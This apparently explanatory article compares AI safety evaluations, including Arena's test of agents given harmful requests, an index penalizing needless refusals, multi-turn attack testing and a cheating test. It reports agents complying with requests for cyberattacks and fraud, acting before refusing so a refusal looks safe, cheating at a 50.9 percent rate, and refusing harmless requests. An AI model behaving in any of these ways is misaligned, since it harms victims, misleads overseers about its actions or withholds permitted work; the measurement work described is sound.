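Arena began testing harmlessness separately in December 2026. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Arena picked 735 requests that agents should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Arena gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models in a sandbox, a closed environment with no internet access. Other AI models judged whether the agent had helped.

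On average, the agents complied in about 15 percent of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6 percent, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4 percent and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2 percent. When each request was tried five times, MiniMax's model carried out 68.3 percent of them at least once. If its failures were purely random, that figure would have been about 95 percent, so it must have refused some requests consistently.

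凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5 percent of cases the model took an action before it refused, so someone who read only the refusal would count the agent as safe. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent for those that began by writing a reply.

Refusing harmful requests is also a different skill from not cheating. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst on Gray Swan's cheating test, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the second safest of the 15 models in Arena's safety test, though Gray Swan may have tested a different version. Arena has not yet run the safety test on closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which hold most of the top places in its other rankings, so we can't compare those rankings with safety results.

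Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents another new index, which covers closed models too and penalizes needless refusals. It averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of similar but harmless requests it answers. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. The average gives more weight to refusing harmful requests, which is reasonable for the grave harms the index covers, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. The index does not yet cover sycophancy, manipulation or bias.

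The index tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open ones without any added safety filter. This imitates what a determined attacker could do, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter off. But an open model that a hospital runs behind a good filter would be safer than its score indicates. Conversation length can also matter. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 37 kinds of behaviour over several turns, because earlier work found that attacks spread over a conversation succeed more often than single prompts.

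### Using a test to judge a ranking

Checking a preference ranking against only one of these tests can mislead. Grok 4.7 ranks outside the top fifteen on text, which would count against the ranking if the Alignment Index were the standard, but in its favour if Gray Swan's test were. Neither result would tell us much about voters' judgement, because they saw none of the behaviour that either test measured.

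Disagreement between tests also limits how closely any ranking can match all of them. If two honesty tests correlate at 0.3, a ranking that matched one perfectly would correlate at only 0.3 with the other. A low correlation between votes and a single test is therefore weak evidence that voters ignore honesty. It is better evidence against using the ranking to predict the behaviour that test measures, whatever the reason for the mismatch.

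A better check would compare the ranking with several tests of the same models on the same date, and adjust for capability. The most useful test for choosing a model is the one closest to the intended work. A company that gives an unsupervised agent access to shared files should worry about a 50.9 percent cheating rate, even if the agent behaves well in most ordinary sessions, because the harm from a single deleted file could outweigh the benefit of hundreds of successful tasks.
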